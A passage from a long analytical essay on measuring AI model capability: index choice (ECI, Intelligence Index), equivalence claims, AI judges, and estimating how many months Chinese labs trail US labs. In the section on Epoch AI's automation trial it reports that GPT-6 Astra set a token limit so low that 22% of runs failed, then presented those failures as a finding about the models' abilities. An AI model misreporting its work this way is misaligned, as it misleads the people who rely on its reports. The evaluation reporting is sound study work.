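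Four numbers also don't rank two models unless one is ahead on all four. Otherwise, someone has to decide how much each ability counts, which brings back the hand-picked weights.

### Whether the units are equal

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a 10-point gain should be as "impressive" from 140 to 150 as from 100 to 110. But this equality comes from the logistic curve used to convert benchmark scores into capability, and nobody has measured capability separately to check whether it holds.

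Suppose three models score 50%, 73% and 88% on a benchmark. A logistic curve makes the two steps in estimated ability between them equal. The complementary log-log curve is a lopsided S-shape that approaches 100% faster than it leaves zero, and it makes the second step only about three-quarters of the first. Its mirror image makes the second step 14% larger than the first. All three curves put the models in the same order, and real benchmark scores may fit several of them about equally well.

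New benchmarks could also stretch the scale, because people write tests that separate current models. If many new tests cover the multi-step reasoning that the newest models are best at, those models' ECI scores can jump even if their other abilities have improved at the usual pace. The formula allows each test its own difficulty and slope, but it assumes that every test has the same basic curve and measures the same ability.

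A defender of the ECI can point out that the choice of curve mostly affects fine detail, and that the index agrees well with a measure in real units, METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. In Ho and colleagues' data, capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

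This is good evidence that the ECI tracks something beyond its own benchmarks, but it doesn't show which units to measure capability in. One 5-point gain might take a model from one-hour to two-hour tasks, and another from 8-hour to 16-hour tasks. These gains are equal on the ECI, but the second is eight times as large in hours. Neither scale is obviously the true measure of capability, so claims that a gap has halved or that progress has doubled in speed depend on which one you use. Ranks are much safer because they depend only on the order of the models.

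### How the choice of index changes a lab's rank

OpenAI's position in September 2026 depended on which version of a single index was used. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reproduces an Artificial Analysis account in which the newly released GPT-6 Astra performed similarly to the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis (2026) also published an account in which Astra was six points above Sol and tied for first place with Claude Fable 5.1.

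The second account matches the scores in version 4.3, so the change of tests probably explains much of the difference. Astra led Sol by 19.2 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which was new in that version. The test has a weight of 10%, so this lead accounts for 1.9 of the six points.

Whether Google ranked ahead of Z.ai depended on which organisation's index you read. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the six labs with a model above 50 on its Intelligence Index. Google was not on the list, which put it behind Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 scored 51. In Epoch AI's August table, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was ahead of GLM-5.2, by 155.1 to 152.7.

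The July version of the Intelligence Index gave 34% of its weight to agent tasks and 24% to coding, while the ECI probably gives more weight to mathematics and reasoning. Google's models may have been weaker at agent work than at exam-style questions. The gap was small on the ECI, where the two models' ranges overlap by about seven points. For a company that wanted an agent to run its software, the Intelligence Index ranking was probably more useful.

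## Judging that one model is equivalent to another

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and within days Artificial Analysis described it as comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Analysts often place a new model by naming an older one that it seems to match. They do this because early scores are incomplete and can conflict, and because a familiar model means more to most readers than "57 on the Intelligence Index". K3 had no ECI at launch. Artificial Analysis's index ranked it third, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but a week later it scored 32.2% in British and American government hacking tests, while the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

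A judgement that two models are equivalent can rest on a developer's claim, an expert's impression, a conversion from another index, or an AI judge's comparison of the models' outputs. Readers can't tell which from a phrase like "about as good as Opus 4.8", so they have to find out where it came from.

### Z.ai's claim and CAISI's assessment

When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it described the model's coding ability as "roughly positioned between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8" when the models used similar numbers of tokens. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which is older than either Opus model.

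These statements don't quite contradict each other, because Z.ai was describing coding and CAISI was describing a wider set of abilities. CAISI's two software tests allow a fairer comparison. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified, 12 points (give or take 5) below Opus 4.8's 87.1%. On the private PortBench it scored 41.7%, 19 points (give or take 12) below Opus 4.8's 60.7%. CAISI also found it significantly weaker on PortBench than Opus 4.6, which is older than Opus 4.7. These results don't fully rule out Z.ai's claim, which was conditional on token use, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at maximum effort and did not match the models by tokens used. But a model just below Opus 4.8 in coding should have come closer on at least one of these tests.

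As with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the disagreement probably comes more from the choice of tests than from inflated scores. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) cites earlier research that compared 180 pairs of scores and found that labs' own results were only 1.1 percentage points too high on average.

CAISI's conclusion also combines measurement with judgement. CAISI measured scores on nine benchmarks, each with a standard error. It used a compressed version of the model, which Z.ai also seems to serve to customers, and partly for that reason it checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published results. It then combined the scores into an overall rating, as it had for V4 Pro, and included some older benchmarks to connect GLM-5.2 to earlier models. That rating is an estimate that depends on which benchmarks CAISI chose. The word "similar" is a judgement, because CAISI doesn't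 specify how close two ratings must be to count as similar. Readers can't check that judgement benchmark by benchmark, because GPT-5.2 appears in CAISI's chart of ratings but not in its table of scores.

The choice of benchmarks may have mattered quite a lot. CAISI had matched DeepSeek V4 Pro with a US model from about August 2025, four months older than GPT-5.2. GLM-5.2 did better than V4 Pro at hacking, but on the seven benchmarks outside cybersecurity the two were never more than 2.1 points apart, and chance could explain each of those gaps. V4 Pro's assessment also included ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which it did badly, while the table for GLM-5.2 has no such test. Some of the apparent progress from V4 Pro to GLM-5.2 could therefore come from the change of tests.

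Later scores from Epoch AI nevertheless support CAISI's overall judgement. On the ECI, GLM-5.2 scores 152.0, GPT-5.2 153.3, Opus 4.7 155.9 and Opus 4.8 157.7. V4 Pro scores 149.2, so CAISI was probably also right that GLM-5.2 was the better of the two Chinese models.

### An expert's impression

Experienced users can judge a model on work that no benchmark covers. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the AI newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) finds that Claude Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but he recommends Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks.

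This is more useful than only claiming that the models are equal, because it shows where they differ. An index can hide such differences. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that soon after its release, GPT-6 Astra had an ECI of 166, while Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. The two models were therefore roughly equivalent on average, but not in either field.

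Nobody can repeat an expert's impression of two models. The expert usually knows which model is answering, picks the tasks, and may have used one model much more than the other. Easy tasks also make models look alike, as everyday questions do on Arena.

### Converting from another index

scaling01 wanted an ECI for K3 before Epoch AI had published one. Many older models had both an ECI and an Intelligence Index score, so the relationship between the two could supply an estimate. The Intelligence Index can't go above 100, whereas the ECI has no ceiling, so scaling01 first converted each index score *I* to log-odds and then fitted a straight line:

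ECI = *a* + *b* × ln(*I* / (100 − *I*))

This reduced the average error by 37% compared with a straight line through the raw scores. It gave 158.3 for K3. When early benchmark results arrived, scaling01 used them to calculate a preliminary ECI directly.

| Estimate for Kimi K3 | ECI | Range |
|---|---|---|
| scaling01's guess | 156–157 | |
| Guess by the commentator Teortaxes | 157–158 | |
| Guess by scaling01's community | 158–159 | |
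| Conversion from the Intelligence Index | 158.3 | 154.5–162.0 (80%) |
| Preliminary calculation | 155.5 | 153.9–158.2 (90%) |
| Epoch AI's later score | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 (90%) |

scaling01 expected the preliminary calculation to be more accurate than the conversion, but it was 1.8 points too low and the conversion only 1.0 too high. Both errors have plausible causes. Agent tasks and coding made up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and K3 was good at those. The preliminary calculation used only a handful of benchmarks, including FrontierMath, where K3 was weak.

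Epoch AI's scores also support Artificial Analysis's original judgement. In the same table, Opus 4.8 is 0.4 points above K3 and GPT-5.5 is 1.3 points above it. Moonshot AI had placed K3 behind Fable 5 and Sol but ahead of the other models it tested. Epoch AI's scores confirm that K3 is behind Fable 5 and Sol. They don't support placing it ahead of Opus 4.8, though 0.4 points is far too small a gap to refute that claim.

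Claude Mythos Preview was harder to place because Anthropic, when it announced the model in April 2026, gave a score only on its own index, the AECI, which uses Epoch AI's method but mostly internal benchmarks. Donahue reads the score as about 190. Outsiders converted it to Epoch AI's scale and got 161.5, 161 and 161. The last estimate, from scaling01, had a 90% interval of 158 to 166.

The close agreement is less impressive than it looks, because all three estimates started from Anthropic's figures. A somewhat different starting point is Donahue's own score for Mythos Preview, 186.6, calculated from the benchmark results in Anthropic's announcement. Donahue also has scores for seven models from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 that appear in Epoch AI's later table. The straight line that best fits those seven pairs is

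ECI ≈ 152.5 + 0.43 × (Donahue's score − 168.6)

For Mythos Preview this gives 160, with a 90% range of about 155 to 165. A model in the middle of the seven would have a range of about 3 points either way. Mythos Preview's range is wider because its score is almost 10 points above the highest of the seven, so the estimate depends on the line continuing past the data.

Skipping the conversion would have been a much bigger mistake. Reading Donahue's 186.6 as an ECI score would put Mythos Preview 24 points above Fable 5. Donahue warns that even two scales built with the same method differ by about 6 to 11 points when one uses labs' own results and the other uses results from other testers.

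Scores from the same index can also mislead if they come from different dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by October 23, Epoch AI had raised Astra's score from 166 to 169 and Fable 5.1's from 164 to 166. Google's new Gemini 4 Argon also scored 166 that day. An analyst who compared Argon's score with Astra's original 166 would have called the two models equal, although Argon was three points behind in the current table.

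### Why two good results prove little

Epoch AI's scores for the related Fable 5 are compatible with the conversion's estimate for Mythos Preview, but they would be compatible with almost any estimate between 158 and 166. Epoch AI first gave Fable 5 a score of 160, which seemed to support the estimate. That score rose to 161.0 in August and 162.5 in a later table. scaling01 thinks Fable 5 is probably a smaller model trained from Mythos Preview, with extra safety training, and that both changes would slightly lower its score. If so, we can't work out Mythos Preview's exact score from Fable 5's.

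K3 is a better test because Epoch AI scored the model itself, but its score was easy to guess. Moonshot's previous flagship, K2.6, has an ECI of 151.0, and Moonshot had admitted that K3 was weaker than Fable 5, which then scored 160. The midpoint is 155.5, the same as the preliminary calculation. A method deserves credit only if it beats this kind of simple guess across many models.

The intervals need more tests too. An 80% interval should contain the true value four times out of five. If scaling01's intervals were too narrow and contained it only half the time, two successes in a row would still happen a quarter of the time. It would take 14 successes in a row to reject, at the usual 5% level, the possibility that the success rate is below 80%.

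Even an accurate interval can be too wide to show which model another is equivalent to. The conversion's range for K3 ran from about the level of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February, to above that of GPT-5.6 Sol, released a week before K3, so it was consistent with K3 being about as good as either model.

### AI judges

An AI judge can also compare two models' outputs directly. A typical comparison goes like this:

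1. Two models do the same task, and the tester removes their names from the outputs.
2. The judge reads both outputs with a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain, and picks the better one.
3. The tester swaps the order of the outputs and asks again. If the judge changes its choice, the result is a tie.
4. After many tasks and pairs of models, a program converts the wins, losses and ties into ratings, as Arena does with human votes.

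Swapping the order of the outputs matters because a judge may favour whichever it reads first. If a judge picks the first of two equally good outputs 60% of the time, a model whose output always came first would appear about 70 Elo points stronger than an equal rival. Judging each pair in both orders cancels this advantage.

Swapping the order of two outputs doesn't remove a judge's preference for the longer one. A specific rubric helps, because padding is less likely to raise a score for "identifies the error in the March accounts" than for "is thorough". Testers can also estimate the effect of length and subtract it, as Arena does for human votes, though both adjustments risk removing some credit for real quality.

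Using a panel of judges reduces the effect of each judge's favouritism towards its own model family but doesn't remove it. If one judge in a panel of three picks its own family's output 60% of the time when the outputs are equally good, and the other two are fair, that family still wins 53.3% of the votes on average, a lead of 23 Elo points.

Those numbers are invented, but real gaps can be about as small. AA-Briefcase, which counts towards the Intelligence Index, combines rubric checks with ratings for analysis and presentation, so its judges can affect a lab's overall position. Artificial Analysis gave K3 an Elo rating of 1,543 on it, second only to Fable 5's 1,574. Under the usual Elo formula, a 31-point lead means winning 54% of comparisons, so a modest bias in the judging could create or erase it. But K3's 727-point lead over K2.6 implies winning about 98% of comparisons, which no plausible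 bias could explain.

Random mistakes cause a less obvious problem, which is that they make models look more alike. Suppose experts would prefer model A's output to model B's on 60% of tasks, and the AI judge agrees with the experts 80% of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly. The judge will prefer A on

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%

of tasks. A's lead shrinks from 70 Elo points to 42, and more tasks won't bring it back. At 50% agreement the judge is tossing a coin and every pair of models looks equal. To find out how far to trust a judge, testers therefore need experts to compare some of the same outputs. They also need to know how often the experts agree with one another, because a judge can hardly match a panel that is itself divided.

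### Finding no difference

A poor test can make unequal models look equal. On a test of ten tasks, the difference between scores of 30% and 70% is near the limit of what chance could plausibly explain. An analyst who treats "no significant difference" as "equivalent" is therefore most likely to call models equivalent when the evidence is weakest.

CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, one of the tests behind that judgement, GLM-5.2 solved 39% of the 285 tasks and Opus 4.6 solved 46%. The 7-point difference has a 95% margin of error of 8 points, so it could be due to chance. But Opus 4.6 could also be as much as 15 points better, so this result doesn't show that the two models are equally capable.

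To show equivalence, the analyst has to decide before testing how large a difference would be too small to matter. Call this margin δ. If *d* is the measured difference and SE its standard error, the models count as equivalent only if

|*d*| + 1.645 × SE < δ

The whole 90% interval around the difference must fit inside the margin. Statisticians call this procedure "two one-sided tests", because it has to reject two possibilities, that the new model is more than δ worse and that it is more than δ better. Each rejection has a 5% risk of error, which is why the interval is 90% instead of the usual 95%. The analyst now has to show equivalence rather than a difference, so if a small or noisy test produces a wide interval, the analyst can't claim equivalence.

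With a margin of 5 points, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 clearly fail the equivalence test on CTF-Archive-Diamond. If the two models are treated as having taken separate tests, 285 tasks are too few for any pair that solves about half of them to pass. Even with identical scores, the interval around the difference in scores would extend 7 points either way. Identical scores would need about 540 tasks to pass, and two truly equal models would need about 1,700 to have an 80% chance of passing. Comparing the models task by task requires far fewer tasks. If they had identical scores and disagreed on only a fifth of the tasks, the interval on 285 tasks would extend 4.4 points either way, just inside the margin.

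The margin has to come first because it is easy to find one that gives the desired answer. GLM-5.2 is 1.3 points below GPT-5.2 on the ECI. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 90% interval for the gap runs from 3.8 points below to 1.3 above. CAISI's "similar" would pass with a margin of 4 points and fail with a margin of 3. Is 4 points small? It is more than the 3.2 points between GPT-5.2 and its successor GPT-5.4, so anyone who cares about that upgrade should choose a smaller margin. (The errors probably move together to some extent, which would make the true interval narrower.)

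### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

People also compare models with human workers, and whether the two count as equivalent depends heavily on the standard. GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, which covers realistic tasks from many occupations. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) points out that AI's economic effects had still remained muted, and attributes this gap to benchmarks' use of clean, self-contained tasks, which automatic scoring requires. Anson Ho, who wrote the piece, instead gave AI agents three of his own jobs. One agent rebuilt an interactive web page, but the new version gave wrong predictions, though it worked. Another wrote an article that, after about forty comments from Ho, he would still rather have rewritten from scratch.

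Epoch AI repeated the exercise on a larger scale in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data centre research and experiment planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt without help. Epoch AI scored the work with the rubric it would use for an employee.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, each meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of the two models' work. Some of the unmet requirements were important. When Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models' abilities.

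In November Epoch AI tested six models again, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...* that none met the employee standard, not even the two that led the ECI. A lab can therefore top an index without having a model that can replace a worker on these tasks.

The choice of tasks makes an already strict standard stricter. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could already do it acceptably most of the time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. Models will keep failing a trial that drops the tasks they can do. The trial also covers only one small research organisation.

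The rubric scores are more useful than the pass mark for comparing labs, because all the models failed. The leaders' October scores were level, while open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks such as coding. But eleven tasks are too few to show that Fable 5.1 and Astra were equivalent, and the average could hide different strengths.

Tests of paid work can also reveal differences between models that score close together on a capabilities index. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI systems can complete real freelance projects, from architecture to video. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of them, Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and Fable 5 completed 16.1%. Fable 5 therefore completed more than twice as many projects as GPT-5.5, although it is less than 4 points higher on the ECI and their ranges overlap.

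## Turning a score into months behind

On the ECI, Kimi K3 falls between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex from February 5, 2026 and GPT-5.4 Pro from March 5. Moonshot announced K3 on July 16, so by this measure it was about five months behind the American frontier. But scaling01 calculated other lags for Chinese models that month, ranging from 1.2 to 11 months. They differ in the index, the method, and whether they look back or ahead.

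### Looking back and looking ahead

"Months behind" usually means the backward-looking lag, which is the time since the frontier was at the follower's present level. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the frontier's present level. It is a forecast that depends on the follower's future computing power, staff and methods.

Suppose the follower is *d* points behind, the frontier rises by *g* points a year and the follower rises by *f*. If both keep to straight lines,

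backward-looking lag = *d*/*g* years

forward-looking lag = *d*/*f* years

The time since the frontier was at the follower's level equals the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier only if both are improving at the same speed. If the gap is 7 points and the frontier rises by 14 points a year, the frontier was at the follower's level 6 months ago. If the follower rises by 10.5 points a year, it will need 8 months to reach today's frontier. At these rates the gap grows by 3.5 points a year, which adds 3 months to the first figure every year.

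### Two ways to measure the backward-looking lag

Labs release models every few weeks or months, so the follower's score rarely matches a frontier model's exactly. An analyst can bracket the follower between the nearest frontier models above and below it. GPT-5.4 Pro scores higher than K3, so counting from its release gives a lag that is slightly too short, 4.4 months. Counting from the release of GPT-5.3 Codex, which scores lower, gives a lag that is slightly too long, 5.3 months. To get a single figure, the analyst can interpolate between the two dates according to the scores.

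The other solution is to fit one trend line to the best American models and another to the best Chinese models, then measure how many months apart the two lines reach the Chinese line's current level.

Bracketing treats a model's release date as the date when its developer reached that level, and it relies on very few dates. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro a month later, the lower figure for K3 would have been 3.4 months. Trend lines depend less on any one date because they use many releases, but they assume steady progress. If a follower's newest model is a much bigger advance than its earlier ones, the line averages it with those weaker models and makes the follower look further behind than it is.

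Breaks in the frontier's trend matter too. scaling01 sees one clear break in the past five years, when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, and possibly another when agents improved in November 2025. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A 7-point gap equals 14 months at the slower rate and 6 months at the faster one, so a lag in months can shrink even if the gap in points doesn't.

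### Kimi K3's lag

These are scaling01's estimates from July 2026:

| Estimate | Intelligence Index | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Backward, bracketing | 1.2–1.6 months | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Backward, interpolated | 1.5 months | 5.3 months |
| Backward, between trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |
| Forward, on Moonshot's trend | | 8.6 months |
| Forward, on Z.ai's trend | | 8.8 months |
| Forward, on the Chinese trend | | 11.0 months |

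The choice of index affects the backward-looking estimates most. Switching from the Intelligence Index to the ECI adds 3.8 months to the interpolated lag and 3.2 months to the lag between trend lines. Switching from interpolation to trend lines adds only 1.4 months on the Intelligence Index and 0.8 on the ECI. K3 did well on the agent and coding tasks that dominated the Intelligence Index at the time, and the models closest to it in score on that index, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, were both less than two months old.

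The two methods disagree on the Intelligence Index because K3 was well above the Chinese trend there. scaling01 is waiting for later releases to show whether K3 was an outlier or the start of a faster trend. But on the ECI, K3's preliminary score was exactly on the Chinese trend, as Mowshowitz notes in *On Kimi K3*. The remaining 0.8 months probably comes from the American side. In Epoch AI's later data, GPT-5.3 Codex was 0.9 points below the frontier's trend line, which is equivalent to about 0.8 months.

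The forward-looking estimates project when Chinese labs will match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7 and to which scaling01 gave an estimated ECI of 161. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 on March 7, 2027. That is 11 months after Mythos Preview's announcement but 7.7 months after K3's, so reading "11 months" as the time remaining from K3's announcement would overstate the wait by more than three months. Moonshot's own trend line reaches 161 sooner, 5.3 months after K3's announcement.

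The forward-looking figures also conflict. A country reaches a level when its first lab does, so China can't need 11 months if Moonshot needs 8.6. They conflict because each line is fitted to a different set of models. scaling01 gives 90% ranges of 7.1 to 10.6 months for Moonshot and 8.7 to 14.4 for China, but these treat Mythos Preview's score as known, although scaling01's own range for it was 158 to 166. At Moonshot's 13.8 points a year, that uncertainty alone could move the 8.6 months to anything from 6 to 13.

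### From score error to time error

To turn an error in a score into an error in time, divide it by the frontier's speed. K3's preliminary ECI had a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2, which is 4.3 points wide. At 14 points a year, that is

4.3/14 × 12 ≈ 3.7 months

The slower the frontier, the worse this gets. At 6 points a year, the same range would be 8.6 months wide.

The bracket of 4.4 to 5.3 months is far too narrow to serve as a margin of error, because it allows for the gap between two release dates but treats all three models' scores as exact. Epoch AI's later score of 157.3 still placed K3 between the same two models, so the bracket didn't change, even though the interpolated lag fell from 5.3 to 4.9 months.

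Epoch AI's trend line gives a less misleading estimate. It passed K3's score of 157.3 around February 10, 2026, 5.1 months before K3. The 90% range for K3's score, 154.7 to 159.7, corresponds to lags of 3.1 to 7.3 months. This range ignores any error in the trend line. It may also be too wide, because some errors in the ECI raise or lower the scores of K3 and its rivals together.

### Ties and the day of measurement

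Analysts also have to decide when two models count as level, and small changes to this rule can change the lag by months. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, has an ECI of 149.2 in the September data. If any higher score counts as ahead, the first frontier model ahead of V4 was GPT-5 (150.0), released 8.5 months earlier. Epoch AI's comparison of the US and China counts models within 1 point of each other as equal. Under that rule, the first model ahead is GPT-5 Pro (150.3), and the lag is 6.5 months. Raising the tolerance to 1.1 points excludes GPT-5 Pro too and reduces the lag to 5.2 months.

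Epoch AI used a looser rule to compare open-weight with closed models from January to May 2026. It recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This gave an average lag of four months. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher score raised the average to six months. The average gap was 8 points, or 6.9 months at the frontier's usual speed, which is closer to the stricter rule's result. The looser rule counts "not significantly worse" as "equal", so noisier scores would make the lag look shorter.

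The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Between a follower's releases, its lag grows by a month every month, then drops when its next model comes out. On July 15, 2026, China's best model on the ECI was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and the frontier had passed its level 7.1 months earlier. K3 cut the lag to 4.4 months overnight. By September 1, no Chinese model had scored higher, and the lag was back up to 5.9 months. An estimate made on the day of a follower's major release is therefore lower than its average lag. Epoch AI's figures are averages over every day in the period, while scaling01's backward-looking figures for K3 apply to its announcement day.

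### CAISI's estimates

CAISI reported that V4 Pro was about eight months behind, and that the American frontier "tends to lead" the Chinese one by roughly that much. On CAISI's own scale, V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28 and performed similarly to GPT-5. GPT-5.5, released 8.5 months after GPT-5, scored 1,260. The frontier had therefore risen by about 54 points a month, so the uncertainty of 28 points in V4 Pro's score corresponds to only about two weeks.

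That margin accounts for chance variation on one set of tests. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks implied a lag of two months, so changing the tests changed the estimate by about six months, many times the statistical error. Epoch AI's scores support CAISI's figure for V4. They place the model between GPT-5 and o3-pro, an OpenAI model from June 2025, which implies a lag of 8.5 to 10.4 months.

But China's lag may have been shorter than V4's. V4 was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, but Epoch AI gives a higher score to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which was released four days earlier. Bracketing puts K2.6 only 5.0 to 6.4 months behind. CAISI's next assessment, of GLM-5.2, implied a lag of about six months.

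UK AISI and CAISI published cybersecurity results for K3 on July 23 but did not give its lag in months. K3 scored 32% on the Chrome tasks, while GPT-5.5 had scored 41% in CAISI's earlier report. GPT-5.5 came out on April 23, so K3 was at least 2.8 months behind on these tasks. Estimating the maximum lag would require the score of an older frontier model that did worse than K3. The comparison is a little rough, because GLM-5.2's score rose by about 3 points between the two reports.

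The institutes' simulated company network shows how much the definition of "reaching a level" matters. K3 completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. Four released closed models had already completed it, and the best of them succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. K3 had caught up if reaching the level means completing the attack at least once, but it was still well behind if it means succeeding in most attempts. The network has no active defenders, so neither standard is much evidence of how the models would do against well-protected companies.

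### Is the gap widening?

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* presented CAISI's V4 report as evidence that Chinese models were falling further behind. But the eight-month figure measures only the size of the gap, which could be stable or even shrinking.

The gap looks smaller and fairly steady on Artificial Analysis's index. Its *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) called the gap "persistent" but as narrow as it had ever been, with the US lead down from more than a year to less than three months. A year later, scaling01 used trend lines on a newer version of the index to estimate the gap at 2.9 months. CAISI and Artificial Analysis were mostly measuring different things. CAISI's tests included hacking and abstract puzzles, where V4 was weak.

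Percentages have made the dispute more confusing. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index called the US-China gap "effectively closed" because the top American model led by 2.7% in March 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the gap averaged 10% to 15% over the year before June, then fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%.

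A small percentage gap in scores can correspond to a lag of many months. K3's ECI is 3.2% lower than Fable 5's, yet K3 was about five months behind the frontier. The percentage also depends on the ECI's zero point, which is arbitrary. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the same gap would be 8.2%. A falling percentage shows that a gap is narrowing only if the scores come from the same, unchanged index.

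Moonshot's releases offer a more consistent comparison. Each had the highest ECI of any Chinese model when it came out. The lags are based on Epoch AI's September scores and trend line.

| Model | Release | ECI | Lag by bracketing | Lag behind the frontier's trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 6.7–7.2 months | 6.3 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.7–7.6 months | 7.3 months |
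| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 5.0–6.4 months | 7.6 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4–5.3 months | 5.1 months |

Bracketing suggests that the lag shrank slowly. Measured against the trend, the lag first grew and then shrank. Each score's error corresponds to between one and two months in either direction, so the table is weak evidence of narrowing and no evidence of widening up to July.

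Longer comparisons don't settle the question either. Epoch AI put China's average lag from 2023 to 2025 at 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. The 14-month lag was in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, so the lag has clearly shrunk since then. But Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models, which include nearly all the leading Chinese ones, rose from 3 months in the period before October 2025 to 4 months in early 2026.

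On scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models overtake American ones on the Intelligence Index in late 2027 but never catch up on the ECI. The ECI forecast depends heavily on Anthropic, whose score rises by 25 points a year with Mythos Preview's estimated score included and by 18 without it.

Estimates from autumn 2026 are just as far apart. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In late November, Ahmed wrote in the same publication that Chinese models might fall behind by up to nine months, under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). These figures may conflict less than they seem to. K3 was 4.4 months behind when Moonshot announced it and 8.8 months behind by the day of Ahmed's article. If a stronger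 Chinese model was released in between, China's lag would be shorter than 8.8 months.

### Models that labs hold back

All these lags run from one release to another, but labs often have a model for some time before they release it. The effect on the lag is

lag between releases = true lag + follower's delay − leader's delay

If the leader waits three months to release a finished model and the follower waits one, a true lag of seven months looks like five. scaling01 thinks American labs test their models' safety more thoroughly than Chinese labs do, which could make the true gap about a month longer than the gap between releases. Epoch AI warns that its estimates of the lag may be too low because leading closed labs don't always release their most capable models.

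Mythos Preview gives an idea of the size of the error. Anthropic's employees had access to it, or possibly to an earlier version, from February 24, six weeks before the announcement. If the version they had was as capable as the announced one, each forward-looking estimate should be 1.4 months longer. The lower end of the bracket for K3's backward-looking lag would rise only from 4.4 to 4.7 months, because the first released model above K3's level came out on March 5, nine days after Anthropic's employees got access.

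A held-back model changes the backward-looking lag only if it passed the follower's level before any released model did. If a lab had finished a much stronger model in June 2026 and held it back, Moonshot would have had much further to go, but K3's lag would still have been five months, even when calculated from perfectly accurate scores. In July, scaling01 suspected that this was the case, and that K3 seemed to have caught up mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models.

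## Whether to trust a trend more than a rank

A rank depends on the gap between two scores, while a trend line uses many scores over a long period. Suppose each ECI score has a standard error of 1.3 points, which is about right for Claude Opus 4.8. The difference between two such scores then has a standard error of 1.3 × √2 ≈ 1.8 points. If one model leads another by one point, there is only about a 70% chance that it is actually better.

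Now take eight scores with the same error, from models released at equal intervals over two years. The standard error of the trend line's slope is

1.3 / √(sum of (*t* − average *t*)²) = 1.3/√3.43 ≈ 0.7 points a year

where *t* is each model's release date in years. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year, that is an error of 5%. So the same measurement error that leaves first place in doubt barely affects the estimated speed of progress.

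First place on the ECI has also changed without either model changing. GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0 in Epoch AI's August table, but Fable 5 leads by 162.5 to 161.7 in the September data. The thirteen reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026 typically lie about 1.2 points from the trend line, which gives the slope a standard error of about 0.6 points a year. Taking two points off Fable 5's score would move it out of first place but lower the slope by less than half a point a year.

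The length of the period matters more than the number of models. This table uses the same formula, with a standard error of 1.3 for every score:

| Scores | Period | Standard error of the slope, in points a year | As a share of 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 years | 0.7 | 5% |
| 8 | 1 year | 1.4 | 10% |
| 4 | 1 year | 1.7 | 12% |
| 3 | 6 months | 3.7 | 26% |
| 2 | 2 months | 11.0 | 79% |

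An estimate of a lab's lag depends on the gap between two scores as well as on the trend, so it can be imprecise even when the trend is precise. For a lag of 6 months, a 5% error in the trend's slope changes the estimate by about a week, but an error of 1.8 points in the gap changes it by about a month and a half.

### Errors that all the scores share

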